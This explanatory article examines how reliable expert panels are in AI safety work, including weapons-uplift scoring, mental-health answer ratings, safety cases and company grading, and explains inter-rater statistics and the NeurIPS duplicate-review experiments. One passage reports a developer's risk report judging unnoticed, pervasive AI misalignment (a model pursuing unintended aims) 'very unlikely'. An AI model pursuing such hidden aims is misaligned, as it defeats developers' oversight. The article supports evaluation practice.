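# How Reliable Are Expert Panels in AI Safety Evaluations and Audits?

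## Where do expert panels enter AI safety decisions, and what makes a judgment unreliable?

An expert panel is a group of specialists whose separate scores or verdicts are combined into one result. Journals use panels to choose papers, and funders use them to choose research projects. In AI safety, panels score things that no instrument measures, such as how dangerous a model's answer is or how well a company guards against disaster. The value of such a score depends partly on whether another equally qualified panel would have given the same one.

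In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, meaning that it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarce knowledge is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Part of the evidence came from experts who worked out attack scenarios with the model and then scored its uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using an AI system. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which roughly matches the description of a 3, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. Anthropic also ran automated tests, and it concluded that the model had not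 crossed the threshold. Its stated reasons, including the model's weak new ideas and poor strategic judgment, closely match what the human testers had reported.

### What the panels judge

The smallest thing a panel judges is a single answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented users, whose troubles ranged from attention problems to suicidal thoughts. They scored each answer on eight factors of safety and quality, using five-point scales. Developers use such ratings to train models, build filters that catch unsafe text and decide whether to release a model, and they usually take the average where raters differ. Jafari and colleagues point out that about a thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised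 field, so the habits of three raters may end up in a product.

Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system cause or assist harm, produces a second kind of material. Testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and then try one prompt after another to make it do that. The people who judge the findings are often the people who produced them. Anthropic's experts scored their own scenarios for uplift and feasibility, on a scale from 0 to 3 where 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. Such scores inform a threshold decision, which depends on whether a score is above or below a fixed line. Anthropic defined its line in words, and it is not obvious which scores would cross it. The same question came up in November 2026, when graders scored plans made with the successor model, Mythos 5.2, out of ten for feasibility and Anthropic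 again judged that the CB-2 threshold had not been crossed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. The threshold decision also did not determine which precautions Anthropic took, since it restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities even though it had placed the model below the line.

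Other panels judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through one whose top claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. These rest on further claims, and ultimately on evidence. A reviewer can express confidence in each claim as a probability from 0 to 1, which is separate from the risk the claim describes. Barrett and colleagues compare this to confidence in a weather forecast, which measures how reliable the forecasting is rather than what the weather is like. If it turns out not to be sunny one time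 in twenty when a forecaster has promised sun, the forecaster should have 95% confidence in the next such promise.

Developers often use words where Barrett and colleagues would use numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment (a model's widespread pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) "very unlikely". It bases this on four supporting claims, two of which call such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer has to judge whether these add up to "very unlikely". They may if the four lines of evidence are independent, but may not if one mistake could undermine all of them. Reviewers can come from outside the company. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier Anthropic report which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not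 adequately support its conclusion. Executives, who may have little technical background, then have to decide how to respond to a verdict that comes as prose without a grade.

Panels also grade whole companies. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute issues twice a year, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and accountability. They used evidence from public documents and a company survey, sorted into 37 indicators. Grades run from A+ (4.3) to F (0). Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within its domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, which earned it a C because a C+ starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale.

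These grades lead to publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a news story, presented them as a ranking, with Anthropic first, Meta up from sixth to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the seven reviewers differed. Only one reviewer was new since the previous edition, which makes it easier to compare a company with its own past, but readers cannot tell how seven other experts would have graded the companies. Experts also answer similar questions in audits, which are outside examinations of a developer's systems or practices against stated criteria. Some laws have begun to require audits.

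### Why judgment fills the gap

Parts of these questions have measurable answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a multiple-choice virology test, which needs no panel to mark it because it has an answer key. There is no answer key for whether a weapon plan would work, because finding out would mean building the weapon. Mental health advice is hard to judge because harm can take months to show, and the same answer may help one user and hurt another for reasons the rater cannot see.

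CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop on AI testing it held in December 2024 that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. If experts spend a week trying and failing to get dangerous help from a model, someone still has to judge how strongly that failure suggests the model is safe. Red-teaming is also subjective before scoring begins, because the company's own predictions about harm influence the choice of testers and the scenarios they try. In a cyberattack, uplift depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the model and the network under attack, but a test of the model alone leaves out the network.

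Older branches of engineering partly replace case-by-case judgment with standards. ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance work is enough.

Automated scoring can still depend on human judgment. *Best Practice* is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. It covers open-ended tasks, for which objective grading criteria are hard to define and testers often use rubrics, written descriptions of what each grade requires. It warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. It recommends checking automated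 scores against human judgments on a representative sample, so any unreliability in those judgments also makes the check less reliable.

### Noise and bias, reliability and validity

Suppose the true danger of an answer is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a developer blocks everything rated 5 or above. One panel of three experts rates it 3, 6 and 9. Another rates it 4, 4 and 4.

The first panel shows noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing. Its errors cancel exactly, which real errors seldom do, so the average is 6 and the developer blocks the answer. A developer who consulted only one of these experts would have a one-in-three chance of letting the answer through. The second panel shows bias, which is an error in the same direction across judgments. Its average is 4, so the developer lets the answer through, and adding ten more experts with the same bias would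 not change that.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein put bias and noise on one scale by squaring the errors. The average squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, which is 0 + 6 = 6 for the first panel and 4 + 0 = 4 for the second. On this measure, someone who can ask only one expert does better with the second, biased panel, while someone who can average all three experts' judgments does much better with the first, noisy one.

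Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel judgments of the same items agree, and statisticians measure it with several coefficients. Validity is the degree to which a judgment tracks what it is meant to measure. A panel can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, experts rating how dangerous chemistry answers are might agree closely because they all respond to how technical an answer sounds. Their scores would be reliable, but valid only as a measure of technical style.

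In real cases nobody knows that the true value is 6, so an onlooker who saw only the two sets of scores would probably trust the panel that said 4, 4 and 4. An organiser can check agreement by giving the same items to several experts, but checking validity takes outside evidence about the truth, and organisers usually call a panel because they lack that evidence. Reliability is still worth checking, because if two qualified experts give the same answer a 3 and a 9, at least one of them is far from the truth.

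### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise by where it comes from.

Level noise arises because some judges are consistently stricter than others, such as a reviewer who marks every company one grade lower than colleagues do. If that reviewer grades all the companies, the ranking stays the same because every company loses the same amount, but a company near a grade boundary may drop to a lower letter. Level noise therefore matters little for a ranking when every judge scores every entry, but it matters a great deal for a pass mark. It can also distort a ranking when different judges score different entries, because an entry's place then depends partly on who scored it.

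Pattern noise arises because judges rank the cases differently. One biologist may worry most about help with acquiring a pathogen and another about help with spreading it, so they disagree about which of two answers is more dangerous, even if their average scores are the same. The Safety Index allows this by design. A reviewer who cares most about whistleblower protection and one who cares most about a company's legal structure can rank two companies in opposite order within the same domain. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use discretion and keeping the panel consistent. Subtracting each judge's average score removes level noise but does not reduce pattern noise.

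Occasion noise is variation in one judge's scores for the same item. A judge may score an answer differently when tired, or just after reading a much worse one. An organiser can detect this only by giving a judge the same item twice, preferably without the judge recognising it. If each judge scores every item only once, the organiser cannot separate occasion noise from pattern noise.

The squares of level, pattern and occasion noise add up to the square of the total noise, so the largest source has an outsized effect. If level noise is 1 point, pattern noise 3 and occasion noise 2, the total is the square root of 14, or about 3.7. Making all judges equally strict on average would remove the level noise but reduce the total only to 3.6, while removing the pattern noise would reduce it to 2.2.

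We can't tell whether the chemist's 0 in the Mythos 5.1 test is noise of one of these kinds. Noise is variation between judgments of the same thing, but each expert rated scenarios from his or her own work with the model. The chemist may be hard to impress or may have had a bad day, or the model may have been useless in that scenario and helpful in the others. Because each scenario has a single rating, from the person who worked on it, we can't separate a difference between experts from a difference between scenarios.

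### When experts hold different values

Experts can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and describe outlooks that are each coherent but incompatible with one another. One puts safety first, another puts the user's engagement first, and a third gives weight to cultural background. For example, if an answer sends a user who hints at self-harm straight to a crisis line, a psychiatrist who puts safety first may well approve, while one who puts engagement first sees it as turning the person away when they ask for help. If the first gives the answer a 5 and the second a 1, the average is 3, a grade that neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises".

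This differs from error in the earlier sense, because an error is a departure from a correct value, and here there is no correct value until someone chooses the standard. The same problem arises in safety cases. Two reviewers may agree that a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a major cyberattack and still disagree about whether that risk is "unacceptable". One Safety Index indicator covers military use of AI, and a reviewer who objects to any weapons work will grade it differently from one who considers national defence legitimate, even if both have the same evidence.

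Experts do not always correctly distinguish a difference in values from an error, however. Whether directive answers drive distressed users away is a question of fact, and a psychiatrist can be wrong about it even if the belief belongs to a respectable clinical philosophy. The scores alone cannot show which kind of disagreement is present, because an expert with stricter values gives the same scores as one who is merely harsh, and a lasting difference in priorities looks just like pattern noise. Someone has to ask the experts for their reasons. In either case, the verdict a developer receives depends on who was on the panel, but the remedy differs. Adding experts averages out independent errors. Where the experts disagree over values, a larger panel only gives a more exact picture of how opinion divides among the people the organiser chose to invite, and someone still has to decide which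 standard applies.

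## How is agreement among raters measured, and how many raters are enough?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "noise audit" for giving several experts the same cases and comparing their answers. Two of them ran one with the underwriters who set premiums at an insurance company. According to Kahneman's account in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), about 50 underwriters read realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and put a dollar value on each. Disagreement was measured as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. For example, the quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the gap is 55% of the average.

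That was also the median gap for the whole audit, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Among the company's claims adjusters, who decide payouts, the median gap was 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median guess was 10%.

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the organiser of an audit does not need to know the correct answers, because if the judgments vary, so do the errors. Such an audit cannot detect bias, so it would not show whether all 50 underwriters were charging too little.

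A percentage gap makes sense for dollar amounts but not for most rating scales. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 1 and a 2 differ by 67% of their average while a 3 and a 4 differ by 29%, though the ratings in each pair are one step apart. Many panels also give verdicts such as "safe" or "dangerous" instead of numbers. Statisticians have developed other measures for both cases.

### Agreement on categories

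The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but it can mislead. Suppose two reviewers sort the same 100 model answers into safe and dangerous. Each calls 10 answers dangerous, but only one of those is the same for both reviewers. They agree on that answer and on the 81 that both called safe, so their agreement is 82%. Two reviewers who each picked 10 answers at random would also average 82%, because they would both call an answer dangerous 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both call it safe 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

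Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, negative when they agree less often than expected by chance, and 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, as the two reviewers do.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an invented example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of unborn babies' heart rates. One calls 30% of them abnormal, the other calls 45% abnormal, and they agree on 85%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 0.52, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

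When nearly all cases belong in one category, kappa can be close to 0 even if raters agree on 85% of cases. Reporting agreement on the rare category separately is therefore useful. When one of the two safety reviewers calls an answer dangerous, the other agrees only 10% of the time, and this is probably the figure a developer most needs to know.

Kappa also depends on the number of categories. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a general practitioner and a health visitor rated the same 366 cases in four categories, from poor to excellent, and kappa was 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised it to 0.19, and also merging "good" with "excellent" raised it to 0.31, although the original ratings were unchanged. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring categories as heavily as one between opposite ends of the scale. Weighted kappa gives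 larger disagreements more weight, so it suits ordered categories better.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, even if some ratings are missing:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between raters who scored the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by comparing scores regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, often using the squared difference for numerical scores.

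### Splitting up the variance

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the reliability of numerical scores as the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose three experts score four model answers for safety from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
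| Answer 3 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Answer 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The scores vary because the answers differ, because some experts are stricter than others, and for other reasons, which make up the residual. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) explains how to estimate each part of this variation from quantities called mean squares.

- **Items.** The answers' averages differ from the overall average of 6 by −2, −1, 1 and 2. The squares of these add up to 10. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of answers) and multiplying by 3 (the number of experts) gives a mean square of 10.
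- **Raters.** The experts' averages differ from 6 by 1, 1 and −2, and the squares add up to 6. Dividing by 2 and multiplying by the 4 answers gives 12.
- **Residual.** Answer 2 averages 5 and expert A scores 1 point above average, so we would expect A to give it a 6. A gave it a 7, which leaves 1 unexplained. Across the table, six scores are off by 1 and the other six by 0. The squares add up to 6, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives 1.

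Averages vary a little because of residual noise even if the answers are equally safe and the experts equally strict, so the next step is to subtract the residual from the other two mean squares. The item variance is (10 − 1) / 3 = 3, the rater variance is (12 − 1) / 4 = 2.75, and the residual variance is 1. The usual form of the ICC is then

ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance) = 3 / 6.75 = 0.44

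In ICC(2,1), the 2 stands for a design in which every rater scores every item and the raters are a random sample of the people who could have rated them. The 1 means the result is the reliability of one rater's score. The rater variance is level noise, and the residual contains both pattern noise and occasion noise.

### Absolute agreement and consistency

Expert C is 3 points stricter than A and B on average, but no two experts put any pair of answers in opposite orders. If C were as lenient as the others, each of C's scores would be 3 points higher, and the answers' average scores would rise from 4, 5, 7 and 8 to 5, 6, 8 and 9. The ranking would stay the same, but with a pass mark of 6, answer 2 would go from a fail to a pass.

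ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so it counts C's strictness as error. ICC(3,1) leaves out the rater variance and measures only consistency, which gives 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 here. Consistency is enough for a developer who wants to pick the safest of four answers, if the same experts score all of them. A developer who applies a pass mark needs absolute agreement, unless someone first corrects the scores statistically for strictness.

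Absolute agreement and consistency can differ greatly for the same scores. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, gave an example in which four judges rate six subjects. AgreeStat reproduces the scores, in which one judge averages 7.67 and another 2.5. Absolute agreement is 0.29 and consistency is 0.71. The consistency of the four judges' average score is 0.91, so a report could make the same 24 scores look very unreliable or excellent, depending on which figure it gave. The statistician Bartko argued that consistency is never a suitable measure of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, because a constant difference in strictness does not affect some analyses. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both agreement and consistency when they differ, because the gap shows that there are constant differences between raters.

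Krippendorff's alpha for the invented table is even lower, at 0.31. The squared difference between two experts' scores for the same answer averages 7.5, compared with 10.9 for any two of the twelve scores, so alpha is 1 − 7.5 / 10.9. A reader cannot judge the panel from "reliability 0.75" or "reliability 0.31" without knowing which coefficient it is.

### How many raters?

Averaging over several raters reduces noise but leaves the differences between items as they are. With k raters, the rater variance and the residual variance both shrink to one k-th of their size. For the invented table, the reliability of the three experts' average is 3 / (3 + 3.75 / 3) = 0.71, compared with 0.44 for a single expert. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from the single-rater reliability r:

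reliability of the average = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Jafari and colleagues found a single-rater ICC of 0.27 for psychiatrists' ratings of mental health answers when they pooled all eight factors. For three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.53, which matches the reliability they report for the raters' average. Reaching 0.80 would take at least 11 raters.

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
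|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 36 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4 |

The first few extra raters help most. If each rater's reliability is 0.27, going from one rater to three raises the reliability of their average rating by 0.26, but going from 11 to 25 raises it by only 0.10. Raising each rater's reliability from 0.27 to 0.50 would reduce the number of raters needed to reach 0.80 from 11 to four.

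The single-rater reliability is an estimate, so Shrout and Fleiss suggest running a pilot study and using the lower end of its confidence interval to choose the number of raters. The 95% interval for the psychiatrists' 0.27 is about 0.25 to 0.29, so a panel would need between 10 and 13 raters. That interval may be too narrow for planning a new panel, because we can learn a lot about these three psychiatrists from 360 answers but little about how much psychiatrists in general differ.

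The average of many ratings can also be reliable when individual raters are not. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated how warm people seemed. The reliability of their average rating was 0.90, but that of a single observer was below 0.30. The researcher reported the 0.90 but drew conclusions about single observers.

### When adding raters does not work as expected

The Spearman-Brown formula holds only if the raters are interchangeable and their errors are independent.

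If experts share a bias, such as rating technical-sounding answers as more dangerous, the ICC increases because the bias looks like a real difference between the answers. For example, if the single-rater reliability is 0.27, 0.17 of that might come from danger and 0.10 from style. Averaging eleven experts' ratings would still give a reliability of 0.80, but only about half the variance in the average would come from danger. Adding more experts would bring the reliability closer to 1, but danger's share of the variance could never exceed 63%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, makes the same point about AI judges, which can agree closely because they share a bias.

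Errors also stop being independent if experts see each other's scores. If two experts copy a third, the three agree perfectly, but their average contains no more information than one score.

In the example from Vanbelle and colleagues, the five obstetricians are not interchangeable. Four of them each call between 6 and 9 of the 20 recordings abnormal, and kappa for those four is 0.75. The fifth calls 12 abnormal, and including this obstetrician lowers kappa to 0.45. A pilot study with only the other four would therefore have greatly overestimated agreement in a panel of five. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't be used to determine whether the fifth obstetrician is too cautious or is noticing problems that the others miss.

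### Finding out where the noise comes from

An organiser who knows only that reliability is low does not know whether to hire more experts, add test cases or rewrite the rubric. A generalizability study, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the ICC by estimating a separate variance for each source of noise. The organiser has to vary a source to measure it. To measure the effect of the rubric, experts score the same answers under two rubrics. To measure occasion noise, they score some answers again weeks later.

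The organiser can then use the variances to plan the real evaluation. Suppose a laboratory wants to rank several models by safety, and every expert scores every model's answers to the same prompts. In an invented pilot study, the variance from real differences between models is 1. Models also do unusually well or badly on particular prompts (variance 4), experts favour particular models (variance 1), and the residual is 6. In the formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives, more prompts reduce the prompt variance, more experts reduce the expert variance, and both reduce the residual:

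reliability = 1 / (1 + 4 / prompts + 1 / experts + 6 / (prompts × experts))

With 20 prompts and 2 experts, the reliability is 0.54. Using 200 prompts raises it only to 0.65, because the two experts' preferences for particular models remain. Using 6 experts with 20 prompts raises it to 0.71, and takes 120 scores per model instead of 400. These figures apply to ranking models. When models are judged against a pass mark, the error also includes differences in how strict the experts are and how hard the prompts are.

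A noise audit of a safety panel can use the same design. The organiser picks realistic cases across the range the panel normally sees, since very similar cases make reliability look low. Experts who could replace one another in the real job then answer the same precise question about each case, without consulting each other. If the panel normally discusses cases before reaching a verdict, two or more separate panels have to judge the same cases, because discussion may widen or narrow the differences between individuals.

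The main obstacle is getting enough cases. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate how many recordings an audit needs in order to estimate agreement of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, if 35% of the recordings are abnormal. Three observers would need 144 recordings, and eight would need 95. At five minutes per recording, 144 recordings would take each observer 12 hours. A safety case can take much longer than five minutes to review, and few developers have close to a hundred of them. Small audits are possible but imprecise. In the example with five obstetricians and 20 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67.

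### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often compare their result with a standard cut-off. For the ICC, Jafari and colleagues use the psychologist Cicchetti's guidelines, in which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. For alpha, they follow Krippendorff, who considers 0.80 good and warns against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Shrout and Fleiss give 0.75 and 0.80 as examples of minimums a researcher might choose.

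These numbers are conventions, and nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong decision. The statisticians who proposed the best-known scale for kappa, in 1977, called its divisions arbitrary. The same number can also have different labels on different scales. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale*, a study of AI treatment recommendations for cancer patients, uses one scale on which a kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" and another on which an ICC of 0.45 is "poor". On Cicchetti's scale, that ICC is "fair", and on the stricter kappa scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, a kappa of 0.45 is weak agreement.

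The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* advises that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. When there is a pass mark, the typical error in points is often easier to use than a label such as "good". In the invented table, the rater and residual variances add up to 3.75, so a single expert's score typically differs from the average of all possible experts by about 1.9 points (the square root of 3.75). For the average of three experts, the typical error is about 1.1 points. Answer 2 averaged 5 and failed by 1 point, so another panel of three could easily have passed it.

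## How often would a second panel reach a different decision on a paper or a grant?

Giving the same cases to a second panel is the most direct way to learn how much a verdict depends on who is on the panel. Organisers seldom do this because it doubles the work. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) consider it too expensive and difficult for most research funders. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose organisers have done it twice, and from a few experiments with research grants.

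### The 2014 NeurIPS experiment

In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submitted papers and sent each one to two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Each paper had at least three reviewers on each committee, and its authors replied to the two sets of reviews separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

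| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the other committee had decided. In total, the committees disagreed on 43 papers (21 + 22), or 26%. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected.

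Two committees that accepted 43 and 44 papers at random would have agreed on about 61% of decisions (0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613). The real committees agreed on 74%, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33. Random committees would have accepted about 11 of the same papers, compared with the actual 22.

Before the results came out, Cortes predicted 25% disagreement, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The result still surprised many researchers, who mostly discussed the other figure, that half of the accepted papers would change. That figure is imprecise because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and a little over 60% of accepted papers would stay the same.

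The average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.55. That correlation and a strict cut-off are enough to explain the turnover, without any further problem in how the committees turned scores into decisions. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts its top 23.5%, the usual rate at NeurIPS, each would reject about half of what the other accepts.

Cortes and Lawrence also used about 6,000 review scores from the whole conference to estimate where the variation came from. Their model divides a score into the quality that the paper's reviewers see in common (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general strictness (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). Strictness, which is level noise, made up only 9% of the total variance. Personal opinion, which combines pattern noise and occasion noise, made up 46%.

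After adjusting for each reviewer's strictness, half of the remaining variance in scores was common to the reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees. However, the first figure is for single reviewers and the second is for averages of at least three. If each reviewer's reliability is 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75 according to the Spearman-Brown formula. A correlation of 0.55 fits a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which would make their scores more similar to each other's than to the other committee's. If so, reliability estimates based on one panel's scores after discussion will overstate how well two panels would agree.

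### The 2021 repeat and the effect of selectivity

By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than 9,000 papers a year, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. That year's programme chairs again sent a tenth of the papers to two committees, this time without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on the 882 of these papers that were still under consideration when the first reviews went out. Both committees accepted 99, only one accepted 203, and neither accepted 580. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and on average 51% of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Kappa, calculated from these numbers, is 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. Decisions were therefore partly random, but had not become more so since 2014.

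The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreements because authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, but neither committee made a final decision on them. Without these 118, the committees disagreed on 27% of the papers.

The programme chairs could also estimate what a stricter or more lenient conference would have done. Area chairs recommended a few of the accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and marked decisions that could easily have gone up or down a level.

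| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Expected if both chose at random | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 89% | 97% | 8% |
| 16.0% (without the weakest accepted papers) | 63% | 84% | 25% |
| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 51% | 77% | 35% |
| 34.4% (with the strongest rejected papers) | 43% | 66% | 35% |

With the strictest cut-off, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with only 3 papers accepted by both. The improvement over random choice is almost identical to kappa, so making the conference that selective would have lowered kappa from about 0.35 to 0.08. When area chairs recommended talks and spotlights, they also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be a more subjective question than whether to accept it. That can't explain the drop at 16%,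 though, because there the committees would have removed only the papers they were least sure about.

A strict cut-off makes results more random because a paper needs both quality and luck to get a very high average from one committee, and it is unlikely to be as lucky with another. Similarly, if a safety panel has to pick the few most dangerous answers from a large number, its list will probably be less repeatable than a rough division into more and less dangerous answers.

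Some of the disagreement at NeurIPS was mild. The committees disagreed on only 16% of the papers if we count decisions as consistent when an area chair had marked them as easy to change. The programme chairs also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right.

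In some more serious cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. Someone who saw only one committee's decision would have had no sign that it was in doubt.

The part of the experiment closest to AI safety was the ethics review. Reviewers could flag a paper for this separate review, for example because of possible harmful uses. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they flagged only 3 of the same papers. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers, since most received no flag from either, but kappa is only 0.11. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers they should flag. Clearer instructions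 might help, but the experiment did not test this.

The programme chairs asked authors to reply to both sets of reviews, but for 50 papers the authors replied only to the set with the higher scores. This may have increased disagreement between the two committees. It may also be why they accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others. The missing replies probably had little effect on the number of split decisions, however, because NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers.

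The programme chairs also asked authors to rank their own papers. Co-authors of the same two papers disagreed on which was better about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had ranked them at random. Co-authors know their papers much better than any reviewer does, so more careful reading seems unlikely to remove most of the disagreement between committees.

### Second opinions on research grants

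Cole, Cole and Simon published the earliest large experiment with grants in *Science* in 1981. Harnad (1985) describes and criticises it in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. Cole and colleagues took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation had already decided, with 25 funded and 25 rejected from each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. New reviewers, between three and four per proposal on average, scored them by post using the foundation's procedures.

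For each field, Cole and colleagues ranked the 50 proposals twice, once by the average score from each set of reviewers. 25% of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Since random rankings would give 50%, they concluded that a proposal's outcome depended about half on the characteristics of the proposal and the applicant, and half on luck in the choice of reviewers.

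Harnad objected that the reversals added no new information, because some reversals are expected from the correlation between the two sets of reviewers' average scores, which was 0.60 to 0.66 depending on the field. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, a correlation of 0.6 means the two sets would reach different decisions on about 30% of applications. Harnad's point is correct, but it is still useful to report both figures, because the decision is what applicants receive and a correlation of 0.6 sounds better than a one-in-four chance of a different result.

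Harnad's other objections matter more for what the experiment can prove. The foundation's programme directors made the funding decisions after reading the reviewers' comments as well as their scores, and in economics they also consulted a panel. Cole and colleagues repeated only the postal reviews, so they could not know how many real decisions would have changed. Programme directors also don't choose from a set in which exactly half the proposals deserve funding.

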